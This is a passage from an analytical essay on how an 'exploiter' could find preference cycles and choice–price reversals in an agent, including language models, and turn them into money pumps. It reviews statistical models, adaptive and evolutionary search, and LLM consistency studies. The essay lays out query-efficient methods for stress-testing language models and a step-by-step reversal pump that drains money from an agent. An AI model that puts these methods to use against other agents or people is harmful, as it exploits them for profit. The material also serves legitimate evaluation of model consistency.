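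A circular part does not always produce a cycle. If the scores were 0.6, 0 and −0.6 with the same circular part, the agent would take A over B and B over C 83% of the time, but it would also take A over C 55% of the time, so there would be no cycle (own calculation). *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) covers the general case for three evenly spaced options, where a cycle appears only when the circular part on each arrow exceeds the difference in score between the first option and the last. A cycle is therefore likely but not certain when Singh and Davidov's lack-of-fit test shows that the circular part is not zero.

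With 100 options, the scores have 99 free parameters and the circular part has 4,851, or one per pair in total. Without further assumptions, we can therefore infer very little about one pair from an answer about another. Singh and Davidov assume that a few cyclic triples account for the whole circular part and look for the smallest set that does. There may be more than one such set, though they expect this to be rare in practice. They work mainly with real-valued comparisons, which suit an agent that can say how much it would pay to swap one option for another.

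*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) starts from choices instead. Its prior pulls most components of the circular part towards zero but lets a few stay large. The model can also use measured features of each pair, such as the gap in the chance of winning, to explain some of the cycles. An exploiter could then apply what it learns about one pair to similar pairs. The fitted model gives a probability that the agent satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. It also gives a graph of the pairwise preferences that the data support, with a limit on the expected share of wrong arrows. Okahara and colleagues tested the model on simulated data and on records of dominance among animals, but they did not use it to choose questions.

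Other models describe each option by several numbers. In the blade-chest model, every option has a "blade" vector and a "chest" vector, and the result of a comparison depends on how each option's blade lines up with the other's chest. If each vector has one entry, each option is a point in a plane, and three points spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin form a cyclic triple (own calculation). Makhijani and Ugander report that the model improves only modestly on Bradley–Terry when the vectors have few entries. It does well when the number of entries grows in proportion to the number of options, but it then has about as many free parameters as there are pairs.

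Makhijani and Ugander propose a majority-vote model. The agent compares two options on an odd number of attributes, with noise in every comparison, and chooses the option that wins on most of them. Suppose three attributes rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option then beats the next one in the cycle A → B → C → A on two of the three attributes, so with little noise the agent makes each of these choices almost every time. If the agent instead followed one of the three rankings, picked at random with equal probability for each choice, it would make each of these choices only two-thirds of the time. With three attributes, the model can represent any choice probabilities among three options, and cycles of any length.

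Models that can produce cycles are harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that if the probability of a choice depends only on each option's own parameters, a model cannot both produce a cycle and have a concave log-likelihood. When the log-likelihood is concave, a fitting algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best fit. Without concavity it can, so an exploiter should fit the model from several starting points.

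The result has a short proof (own derivation). Suppose the log-likelihood is concave and the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A more than half the time each. Averaging the numbers that describe the first option in each comparison gives the same imaginary option as averaging those for the second, because each average includes A, B and C once. By concavity, the first average must beat the second more than half the time. This is a contradiction, because an option beats an identical one exactly half the time.

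The proof does not apply when the circular part belongs to pairs rather than to single options. The model is then an ordinary logistic regression with a concave log-likelihood. The exploiter therefore has to choose between this pairwise model, which is easy to fit but needs extra assumptions to predict unasked pairs, and the single-option model, which predicts them directly but whose fitting procedure may end at a poor fit.

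### Hunting for one cycle

A model that allows cycles still has to be put to the right use. Learning all of an agent's preferences means asking wherever the model is uncertain, but an exploiter needs only one cycle. Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem active search: finding members of a rare class with as few tests as possible, without having to classify everything else. For an exploiter, the search could run as follows:

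1. Fit a model that allows cycles to all the answers so far. Draw 1,000 complete versions of the agent from it, with likelier versions coming up more often.
2. For each triple, count the share of versions in which it is cyclic. This estimates the probability that the triple is cyclic.
3. For each pair, estimate the chance that settling it would complete a cycle, and divide by the number of queries this would take. Ask about the pair with the highest result.
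4. If the answers complete a cycle, confirm it with fresh queries, without using the model. Otherwise, or if the check fails, add the new answers and return to step 1.

With 100 options, the second step means checking about 162,000 triples, which a computer can do quickly. Checking every triple becomes impossible when there are too many options to list.

Dividing by the number of queries needed to settle a triple favours triples with large margins, where the agent chooses more consistently. Suppose one triple has a 30% chance of being cyclic, but the agent picks its more frequent choice in each pair only 60% of the time. Ten other triples each have a 10% chance of being cyclic, and the agent picks its more frequent choice 80% of the time. Settling the first triple takes about 161 queries on average. Settling all ten others takes about 150 and, if they are independent, has a 65% chance of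 finding at least one cycle (own calculation).

The third step cannot be used at first, because no single answer can complete a cycle until the exploiter has settled two pairs in the same triple. Until then, it makes sense to ask about pairs that belong to several promising triples.

With Tversky's gambles, the best question for learning the agent's threshold may not be the best one for finding a cycle. Suppose an agent with a 10% error rate has chosen A over C. An exploiter who wants to learn its threshold should ask about a pair three places apart, such as A and D, which gives 0.50 bits of information, compared with 0.46 for A and E. But asking about A and E is more likely to lead to a cycle, because there is a 62% chance that the agent prefers E to A and C to E. A, C and E would then form a cyclic triple, with only C–E left to ask about. Asking about A and D leads to a cycle in the same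 way only if the threshold is exactly 2, which has a probability of 31% (own calculation).

If the agent is reliable and the model is right, the hunt takes three queries. The exploiter first asks about A and C.

- If the agent takes A, the exploiter asks about A and E. A choice of E means that the agent will take C over E, which completes a cycle.
- If the agent takes C, the exploiter asks about A and B. A choice of A means that the agent will take B over C, which completes a cycle.

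Any other second answer means the agent has no cycle among the five gambles. If the agent has a cyclic triple, an exploiter who asked about the ten pairs in random order would need about 6.4 queries on average to complete one (own calculation).

A model can save more queries when the list is long. After ranking 100 options, an exploiter still has at least 4,377 pairs it hasn't asked about, and a reversal on any of them would complete a cycle. Suppose a model correctly assigns 100 of those pairs a 5% chance of being reversed and the rest a 0.1% chance. Asking about the 100 first would find a reversal after about 20 queries on average, compared with about 470 for random probing (own calculation).

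### Experiments with adaptive questions

Chapman and colleagues tested DOSE on the answers of 120 students who had each made the same 140 choices between gambles and sure amounts. They let DOSE pick the order of the questions for each student and compared its estimates with those from a random order. Twenty questions chosen by DOSE gave about as much information on attitudes to losses as 45 random ones, and about as much on attitudes to risk as 55. The students' true preferences are unknown, so error was measured against the estimates from all 140 answers. After 20 questions, the average error was 12% with DOSE and 21–22% with random questions.

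*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* reports a simulation of 10,000 participants whose true preferences were known. DOSE's estimates were at least twice as close to the truth as those from two standard methods, one that uses lists of prices and one that uses a menu of lotteries. It also reports that, in a survey of 2,000 Americans, DOSE was faster than other methods and gave more stable results over time.

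DOSE could not have detected a cycle in any of these people. Its model gives each option a value that does not depend on which option it is paired with, and it treats choices of the lower-valued option as mistakes. A separate number for each person measures how consistently they choose, so a person with cyclic preferences would probably get a low score and look careless.

Language models can also ask the questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's own predictions to estimate the expected information gain of each possible question. In 20 Questions and in tests of inferring a user's preferences, this worked substantially better than prompting the model for good questions, and better than other adaptive strategies.

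Researchers can also choose efficient questions for language models in advance. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* picks pairs from a grid of 170 bundles using D-optimal design. This method adds the pair that most improves the overall precision of the estimates, under a model in which utility depends on a bundle's average payoff and risk. The open-weight models answered 680 of these pairs and the frontier models answered 400, all in both orders. This is far fewer than the 14,365 pairs that the 170 bundles form (own calculation), but the method isn't designed to include all three pairs of any triple.

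None of these studies measured how quickly a method finds a cycle. DOSE's adaptive questions had an advantage of a little more than two to one, but for estimating a few numbers. The advantage could be larger for an exploiter, because cycles may be rare and a good model would show where to look, or it could disappear if the model is wrong.

### When the model is wrong

An agent might ignore small gaps in the chance of winning only when that chance is high. It notices that B is more likely to win than A, and C more likely than B, but it treats C and D as equally likely to win, and D and E as well. It therefore takes C over D and D over E, but it notices the larger gap between C and E and takes E over C. The exploiter with the three-query plan would see the agent take C over A and then B over A, conclude that it notices every gap, and give up after two queries, missing the cycle of C, D and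 E.

A wrong prior can also make false cycles look convincing. In the earlier example, with 1% of triples cyclic and 10% of answers wrong, only about 8% of apparent cycles were real. An exploiter who started from a prior of 10% would estimate that 47% were real (own calculation). The confirming queries should therefore not rely on the model.

Chapman and colleagues found that DOSE's data remain useful even if the first model is wrong, because researchers can fit a different model to the same answers. An exploiter could refit the answers with a model that allows cycles, but the data would still lack answers to questions that the first model gave no reason to ask.

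The agent may also change its answers if it realises that they affect later offers. For example, someone may turn down a sure $5 in the hope that the next offer will be $6. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive designs generally give people some incentive to misreport, but consider this a minor concern in practice. A resettable copy does not remember earlier questions, so it cannot work out how its answers change later ones.

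An exploiter can limit how much a bad model slows the search by using it for every other question and picking the rest at random from the unasked pairs. If the agent is reliable and its options are already in order, the search then takes at most about twice as many queries as random probing, even if the model is useless (own calculation).

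## Searching option spaces too large to list

If a job offer has ten attributes, such as salary, rank and holidays, and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰ possible offers, or about 9.8 million. These make about 48 trillion pairs, and asking about each pair once at one cent a query would cost roughly $480 billion (own calculation). Describing options in free text allows even more of them. No exploiter can rank all the options in such a space, or check every triple of them against a model of the agent.

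Random batches still work, because an exploiter that can generate options can draw 16 of them without a list. If cycles are rare, it may do better to treat the search as an optimisation problem, scoring each triple and then changing the options to raise that score.

### The weakest leg

Let p_AB be the probability that the agent takes A over B. The weakest-leg score of a triple is

S = min(p_AB, p_BC, p_CA) − 1/2

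The score S is positive exactly when the agent's majority choices form the cycle A → B → C → A. The same answers give the score for the reverse cycle, so the exploiter can track both. If S is above 1/6, all three probabilities are above 2/3 and add up to more than 2, so no mixture of rankings could produce them.

Suppose an agent takes A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 40% of the time. The score is −0.1, so there is no cycle. The exploiter raises the salary in C a little. The agent now takes C over A 55% of the time and still takes B over C 60% of the time, so the score is 0.05 and the triple is cyclic. If the exploiter had raised the salary further, the agent might have started to prefer C to B, which would have broken the cycle at a different leg.

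A yes-or-no test would have recorded no cycle before the change and would not have shown how close the triple was to forming one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar limitation for language models that judge other models' answers. Two test scenarios had the same share of non-transitive cases, but a graded measure showed more non-transitivity in one of them. The paper also found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments generally became less transitive as the models it compared got closer in quality. Options that the agent likes about equally may therefore be a good place to start, although small margins take more queries to measure.

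### What one step costs

Changing one option affects two of the three pairs. With 25 repeats per pair, the first triple takes 75 queries and each later step takes 50, so a search of 100 steps takes 5,075 (own calculation). The exploiter can reduce this in two ways:

- It should change only an option on the weakest leg. In the example, C–A is the weakest, and no change to B could lift the score above −0.1.
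- It should query the weakest leg first. If that leg has not improved, the exploiter can reject the change after 25 queries.

It is probably best to ask a language model about each pair in a separate call. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies models that judge whether a scenario breaks a set of rules. The models' overall verdicts almost always agreed with their verdicts on individual rules when both came from the same call, but every model was substantially inconsistent when they came from separate calls. Preferences may behave differently from these judgments about rules.

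With 25 repeats, the standard error near 50% is 10 percentage points, so a change that raises a leg from 50% to 55% will appear to lower it about 31% of the time. Reducing this error rate to 5% takes about 270 repeats per pair, or 540 queries per step (own calculation).

Keeping every apparent improvement also favours lucky estimates. Suppose an agent tosses a coin for every answer, so that every triple has a true score of zero. If each pair is queried 25 times, at least 60% of a pair's answers will favour a given option 21% of the time. If the exploiter keeps one such pair and repeatedly changes the third option, the other two pairs will both reach 60% in the directions needed for a cycle after about 22 changes on average. The exploiter will then have used about 1,100 queries to find an apparent score of 0.1, although there is no cycle (own calculation). It should therefore repeat the queries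 for all three pairs before accepting a change, because the estimate for the unchanged pair may have been lucky too.

### When the score is flat

A reliable agent's score is always either −1/2 or 1/2. Almost every change leaves it at −1/2, so the exploiter cannot tell whether it is getting closer to a cycle.

One remedy is to vary the query in ways that shouldn't matter. *Jagged Judges* (2026), which tests whether language models stick to their verdicts, adds a different string of 64 random characters to the system prompt in each of ten trials. If an agent always gives the same answer to an identical query, an exploiter could use similar variations to measure the percentage of trials in which it picks each option. That percentage would show how easily irrelevant text changes the answer, which may differ from how strongly the agent prefers one option.

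Price queries can give a graded score directly. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a user to language models and asked how much the price of a second offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and a first. A positive amount means the user prefers the second offer. One test compares the direct answer for A and C with the sum of the answers for A and B and for B and C. Across their tests, they found large, persistent inconsistencies in six models for flights, apartments and hotels. They chose the comparisons in advance, without searching for the worst ones, and the answers concern the described user's preferences rather than the model's own.

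The gap between the value of moving directly from A to C and the total value of moving there through B can be large without a cycle. If moving from A to B is worth $10, from B to C $10, and from A to C only $5, the gap is $15, but the agent consistently ranks C first and A last. A better score is the smallest of the three amounts around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, which is positive only when there is a cycle. Here it is −$5, for the move from C back to A (own calculation).

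An exploiter who can read a language model's logits has a similar choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* includes the sum g_AB + g_BC − g_AC in a training loss, where each g is the gap between two options' logits. The sum is zero when the first two gaps add up to the third, but like the dollar gap, it can be large without a cycle.

### Four ways to choose the next triple

Random sampling needs only a way to draw options. It cannot get stuck, but it does not use near misses to guide later draws. If one triple in a million is cyclic, it takes about a million tries on average to find one.

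Hill climbing, which makes one change at a time and keeps the improvements, relies on similar triples having similar scores. But Butler and Pogrebna found that small changes to the payoffs removed most of the cycles from their most productive triple. Hill climbing also stalls when no single change raises the score, even if changing two options together would. The usual solution is to restart from another triple, perhaps one of the ready-made designs.

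Evolutionary search works on many candidates at once. In each generation it keeps the best, combines parts of them, and makes small random changes. It is less likely to get stuck in one part of the option space than a search that follows a single candidate, but it needs many more evaluations.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the answers so far and uses it to predict the scores of untried triples, with an uncertainty for each prediction. A common rule for choosing the next candidate is expected improvement, the average amount by which its score would exceed the best so far, counting zero whenever it falls short. Unlike information gain, expected improvement counts only the chance of finding a better triple. Bayesian optimisation suits an exploiter that can make only a few queries, but the model must allow cycles and needs some numerical description of the options.

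For text, the description could come from embeddings, the lists of numbers language models use to represent a passage. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, extracted features from embeddings of more than 27,000 pairs of responses and used them to predict the choices of three language models. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) comes closer to a full search. A language model writes new candidates based on earlier ones and judges them in pairs, and a method derived from Bayesian dueling bandits guides the search. But it assumes that every candidate has a fixed utility and looks for the best one, so an exploiter looking for cycles would have to replace both the utility model and the goal.

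### Directed search against a chess engine

The clearest comparison of random and directed search for inconsistencies comes from chess. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human and rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same.

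The genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary search, started with 1,000 random positions and scored each one by how much its rating changed when the board was rotated by 180°. It then swapped pieces between the highest-scoring positions, and moved or replaced pieces at random. It restarted after at most 20 generations and stopped once it had examined 50,000 positions in total. Random search examined the same number. The table shows the share of positions in which the rating changed by more than a given amount.

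| Change in rating | Random search | Genetic search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9%, 8.8%, 8.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7%, 3.8%, 3.7% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0%, 1.2%, 0.9% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.3% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09%, 0.2%, 0.08% |

Random search found more small failures, but for changes above 0.5 it found one in about 2,000 positions, while the genetic search found one in 200 to 500. Fluri and colleagues describe the genetic search's advantage as up to ninefold, which matches the first run's figure for changes above 0.75.

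The genetic search's advantage per evaluation may be larger. In their main experiment with random positions, Fluri and colleagues tried seven rotations and reflections of each board and recorded the largest change. If they did the same here, each random position took eight evaluations, compared with two in the genetic search (own calculation). Recording the largest of seven changes would also help explain why random search found more small failures.

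An exploiter cannot count on the same advantage. These results concern evaluations of a game, and each failure involves two ratings of one position, not a cycle of three preferences. The engine also gave graded, almost noise-free ratings, so the search did not have to handle flat scores or lucky estimates. If each of the 50,000 candidates had been a triple with 25 repeats per pair, the search would have taken 3.75 million queries (own calculation). An exploiter also needs only one cycle, whereas many of the failures a genetic search finds may be variants of each other.

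Directed search matters more as failures become rarer. When Fluri and colleagues let the engine search eight times as many moves before each rating, failures in another test fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They expect that some inconsistencies in stronger models may be so rare that only a directed search can find them.

### Searching a model of the agent first

Another way to save queries is to run the whole search on a model of the agent and then test only the best candidates on the agent itself. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, did this with human choices between lotteries. They trained a neural network on 8,831 pairs of lotteries to predict how many people would choose each one. One of their algorithms then adjusted the payoffs and probabilities to make the network's predictions as hard as possible for expected utility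 theory to explain.

For lotteries with two payoffs, the search produced 881 predicted violations. In 753 of them, the network predicted that people would choose a lottery that was plainly worse than the alternative. The others were reversals between two related choices, some of a kind that Mullainathan and Rambachan had not seen in the literature. They tested 60 predicted reversals, including some with three payoffs, on about 1,050 people. The violation rates were 11.4% and 8.5% for two types of two-payoff reversal and 7.2% for the three-payoff ones, not far below the rates in experiments on well-known paradoxes. Occasional mistakes could also explain many of these answers. The violations involve preferences but are not cycles.

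A search of this kind tends to end up where the model is most wrong. Mullainathan and Rambachan prove a bound on the error in the violation their search finds, and this bound depends on the network's worst error anywhere in the space. A network that predicts most choices well can therefore still lead to many false candidates.

### Automatic searches on language models

The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) describes adversarial attacks that make models less consistent as underexplored. Several projects have automated part of the search, but for failures other than preference cycles.

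In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested beliefs for consistency. They used a language model to write sets of logically related questions, such as whether an event will happen and whether it won't, and scored the forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Like the weakest-leg score, this measure reflects the degree of inconsistency. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the guaranteed profit is about one cent in a market with a $1 subsidy. The system generated and filtered the questions without using the forecaster's answers to decide what to ask next.

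*BiasScope* (2026) uses the answers from a language model judge to look for biases that lead it to pick the worse of two responses. A second model proposes new biases based on the judge's mistakes and the judge's explanations for them, and keeps those that pass a test. An exploiter could use the same loop to rewrite options, by showing another model the current triple and asking it to strengthen the weakest leg. Generating these suggestions would not require any queries to the agent.

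In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) searched for changes to a text, such as typos and synonyms, that alter a language model's answer. They compared four evolutionary algorithms with random search on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Of these, MOEA/D gave the best results but took the most computation. To stop the search from rewarding gibberish, they multiplied the share of changed answers by a measure of how well the text kept its meaning. In their example, a light edit that changes 33% of answers scores 0.29, while a heavy one that changes 68% scores 0.07. They tested robustness to rewording and did not study preferences.

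An exploiter needs a similar safeguard, because a high-scoring option is useless if nobody can supply it. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), a genetic algorithm without such a safeguard searched for error-correcting codes that could hold as much information as possible. It scored 47% higher than a search guided by a language model, with about a fifteenth of the evaluations, but it settled on codes that could not correct even one error.

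### Does a larger space help?

Adding options can create preference cycles but never removes them. Comparisons may also be harder to keep consistent when options have more attributes. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) found that language models judging responses against a checklist had fewer inconsistent preferences when they assessed each item separately than when they assessed them all at once.

How easy those cycles are to find depends on where they are. Suppose a job candidate's preferences are cyclic only among offers that differ in salary and rank but match on the other eight attributes. Three random offers match on all eight about once in 150 billion draws, so random sampling would almost never find a cycle. An exploiter who fixes those eight attributes has only 25 offers, or 300 pairs, to compare (own calculation).

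If the agent's preferences over the whole space are far from transitive, the fraction of triples that are cyclic has a lower bound that does not depend on the number of options. A larger space then contains more cycles, and they are no harder to find by random sampling. A large space hinders the exploiter mainly when the cycles are confined to a small part of it and the exploiter does not know which part.

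## Finding reversals between choices and prices

An agent can choose consistently between options and still be exploited by a money pump. If its choices follow one ranking and its prices follow another, its choices among the options contain no cycle. But wherever the rankings disagree about a pair of options, A and B, the agent chooses A over B and puts a higher price on B. An exploiter can profit from this preference reversal using only those two options and money.

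### The reversal pump

Recall the agent that chooses A over B but values A at $40 and B at $60. An exploiter who owns both can trade as follows:

1. Sell B to the agent for $59, which is $1 less than B is worth to it.
2. Offer A in exchange for B. The agent prefers A and accepts.
3. Buy A back for $41, which is $1 more than A is worth to the agent.

The exploiter owns both options again, and the agent has lost $18. With better prices, the exploiter could make just under $20 a round, plus any premium the agent would pay on the swap.

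The agent buys B in the first step and sells A in the third, so the exploiter needs to know the most the agent would pay for B and the least it would accept for A. These prices may differ from the ones that showed the reversal, because people usually ask more for a gamble they own than they would pay to play it. If the agent would ask $60 for B and $40 for A but would pay only $38 for B, the exploiter sells B for $38, buys A for $40, and loses $2 a round.

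### Counting the queries

If the agent states a price when asked, n price queries rank n options by price. The exploiter can then ask about random pairs until the agent chooses the option it priced lower. If the agent does this on a share ρ of the pairs, the search takes about 1/ρ choice queries on average. With 100 options and ρ = 10%, finding a reversal takes about 110 queries in total, whereas ranking the options by choice queries alone can take 573.

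When reversals are this common, the exploiter can price one option at a time and ask the agent to choose between the new option and each earlier one, rather than pricing the whole list first. On average, it would find a reversal after pricing about five options and making about ten choice queries, for a total of about 15 queries (own calculation, treating pairs as independent).

If the agent's choices are known to be transitive, the exploiter can also rule out reversals by asking only about neighbours in the price ranking. An agent that chooses the higher-priced option in each of those pairs must rank all the options by price. For 100 options with different prices, this takes 100 price queries and 99 choice queries, compared with the 4,900 needed to rule out a cyclic triple (own calculation). But neighbours may differ in price by only a few cents, so an exploiter looking for profit should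 start with pairs with larger price differences.

Some agents won't name a price and will only accept or refuse offers. A binary search can find such an agent's price for an option in about log₂ n queries, where n is the number of possible prices. With 100 possible prices, each search takes at most seven queries, so checking a pair of options for a reversal takes at most 15, seven for each price and one for the choice between them. Pricing 100 options this way could take 700 queries, more than ranking them by choices.

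Asking for the choice first reduces the number of queries from 15 to nine (own calculation). If the agent chooses A, the exploiter finds A's price in at most seven queries and then offers B at one price step above that. If the agent accepts, it has priced B above A despite choosing A. If the agent chooses B first, A and B switch roles. The exploiter would need more queries to find the size of the price difference.

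A reversal is easier to find than most cyclic triples because its third option is a sum of money, and the exploiter already knows that the agent prefers more money to less. Each accepted or refused offer therefore also settles comparisons with many other sums. In the example, an exploiter who happened to try $50 would need only three queries.

### One likely prize and one large prize

The best-known reversals involve pairs of gambles. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired a "P bet", likely to win a modest amount, with a "$ bet", less likely to win a large amount. In one pair, the P bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The $ bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected people to choose between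 bets mainly by the chance of winning but to price them mainly by the amount they could win.

In three experiments, participants first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately. The last row of the table is calculated from the figures above it.

| | Selling prices, imaginary bets | Buying prices, imaginary bets | Selling prices, real bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 173 | 66 | 14 |
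| Pairs of bets | 6 | 49 | 6 |
| Chose the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose the $ bet, priced the P bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Share of P-bet choices reversed by the prices | 83% | 51% | 56% |

People who chose and priced at random would reverse on half the pairs, so the total number of reversals proves little. However, random reversals would go in both directions equally often, and the observed reversals did not. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested a model in which each person has one true preference and makes errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If p is the probability of truly preferring the P bet, the data from the three experiments require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

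An exploiter could ask each person to choose between one pair of bets, and ask for the two prices only if they choose the P bet. At the rates in the table, finding a reversal in the expected direction would take about 4.8, 7.6 and 6.7 queries on average. The same calculation gives 5.1 queries to find one cyclic answer on the Butler and Pogrebna triple that produced cycles most often, and 11.3 averaged over their ten designed triples (own calculation).

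The 49 pairs in the buying experiment also show how to design better bets. People chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet had the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when it had the smaller one, but the losses had no such effect on prices. A larger ratio of the $ bet's prize to the P bet's led more people to price the $ bet higher, but made almost no difference to their choices. An exploiter can therefore raise the loss on the $ bet to make the agent choose the P bet, and raise the prize on the $ bet to make the agent overprice it. The most productive pair, on which 40 of the 66 people reversed, had both features. Its P bet won $1.10 or lost 10 cents, and its $ bet won $9.20 or lost $2.

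Much of the overpricing seems to disappear when people have to buy. The average selling price was $3.56 above expected value for the $ bets and 7 cents below it for the P bets, which suggests a profit of $3.63 a round for two bets of equal expected value. But the average buying price for $ bets was 4 cents below expected value. An exploiter who sold the $ bet at that price and bought back the P bet at its average selling price would make 3 cents (own calculation). The comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different people and different bets, and someone who reverses strongly would pay more than the average person. Still, an exploiter should measure the buying price of the $ bet before planning any trades.

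People still reversed when they played for real money and had careful instructions. In the experiment with real bets, participants answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Afterwards, the experimenter interviewed 11 people who had reversed and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the experimenter described the money pump to them, and two refused to change anything.

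Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals outside the laboratory. Their *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that casino patrons in Las Vegas reversed on bets with both negative and positive expected value. Grether and Plott (1979) varied the procedure in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* and still found reversals. They also observed that incentives strengthened the effect, although later researchers have questioned the measure behind that conclusion.

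### Why choices and prices disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain reversals by how people work out a price. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The $ bet needs a much larger adjustment than the P bet, and people don't adjust enough, so they price it too high. When they choose between two bets, they can compare the odds directly and have no such starting point. If this is right, an exploiter should look for options that display a large sum of money the agent is unlikely to receive, and reversals should be rarer when neither option displays a sum of money.

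Another explanation is that the preferences themselves are cyclic, as regret theory predicts. If so, the cycle should appear even when the exploiter asks for no prices and only offers choices between each gamble and a sure amount. Loomes and colleagues used such choices with two gambles and £4 for certain, and the more common cycle they found corresponds to the usual reversal. An exploiter who finds a reversal with stated prices can test for it again with sure amounts. If the reversal disappears, the agent will probably refuse at least one of the trades.

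Random variation can also make a single choice disagree with a single price. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to a combination of random choice and the way people are asked to respond. In an example from *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), a person can either choose between $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30, or state what the gamble is worth to them. A stated value below $14 suggests they prefer the sure amount. Suppose an agent values the gamble at $15, but its stated values vary around that figure with a standard deviation of $5, and it chooses correctly 90% of the time. Its choice and its stated value will disagree 44% of the time, although it has only one underlying value for the gamble. Averaging the stated values would solve this, but reducing the chance of an average below $14 to 5% takes 68 price queries (own calculation).

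The pricing method may create the reversal too. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with real bets used a method developed by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant names a minimum selling price, and a roulette wheel determines an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the participant sells the bet for the offer. Otherwise, they play the bet. Someone who maximises expected utility does best by naming exactly what the bet is worth to them, but this isn't true of every agent.

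One example is an agent that judges every gamble by its median payoff, with offers equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10 (own calculation).

- A 30% chance of $16 has a median of $0, so the agent would take any sure amount instead. But if it names a price of s dollars, the median payoff of the whole procedure is 5 + 0.3s dollars, as long as s is no more than about $7.14. It therefore names $7.14.
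- An 80% chance of $4 has a median of $4. No price can raise the median payoff of the procedure above $5, and a price above $5 lowers it. The agent therefore names at most $5.

The agent chooses the second gamble over the first but names a higher price for the first, which looks like a reversal. With accept-or-refuse offers, it would value the first at nothing and the second at $4, which matches its choice. Before relying on a price obtained by a method like this, an exploiter should make the agent an accept-or-refuse offer at that price.

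### Language models

Language models also show the classic reversal, according to *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It suggests three possible causes:

- A question about a selling price may draw the model's attention to the larger payoff, and a choice may draw it to the odds.
- The model may switch between several ways of answering, each of them consistent. The reversal could then disappear in a single conversation, so an exploiter should test the whole sequence of trades in one.
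- The model may recognise the experiment from its training data. An exploiter could check this by disguising the gambles, for instance as bonus schemes.

Ford and colleagues' August 2026 study provides the most detailed figures on price consistency. The researchers asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, what price change would make a described user indifferent between two offers, and the most the user would pay for each item on its own. For example, a model might put the user's maximum at $300 for one flight and $350 for another. If the flights cost $220 and $300, the first is the better deal by $30. If the model also answers that the second flight's price would have to rise to make the user indifferent, it has reversed its preference.

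Ford and colleagues ran each query 15 times and made 48 such comparisons per model. The two methods gave significantly different amounts in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Full reversals, in which they significantly favoured opposite offers, were much rarer.

| Model | Amounts differ | Preferred offer reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
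| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

A perfectly consistent model could produce one reversal in 48 by chance, so the last two rows are weak evidence. The comparisons took 1,620 calls per model, or 270 for each reversal in Claude Opus 4.8 (own calculation). An exploiter could probably find reversals with fewer calls by choosing pairs likely to reverse, which the researchers did not do. However, the researchers inferred each choice from the sign of the stated amount instead of asking the models to pick an offer.

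Hotels had the largest pricing errors but the fewest reversals. After the researchers fitted the most consistent set of values they could to each model's answers, the typical remaining error was 19% to 45% of the listed price for hotels, but only 2% to 6% for flights and apartments. Yet only one of the 72 hotel comparisons reversed, compared with 12 of 108 for flights and six of 108 for apartments (own calculation). One likely reason is that the hotels ranged from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so even a large error rarely changed which offer was better. An exploiter should therefore compare offers of similar value to find reversals quickly, but it also needs the errors to be large to make money from them.

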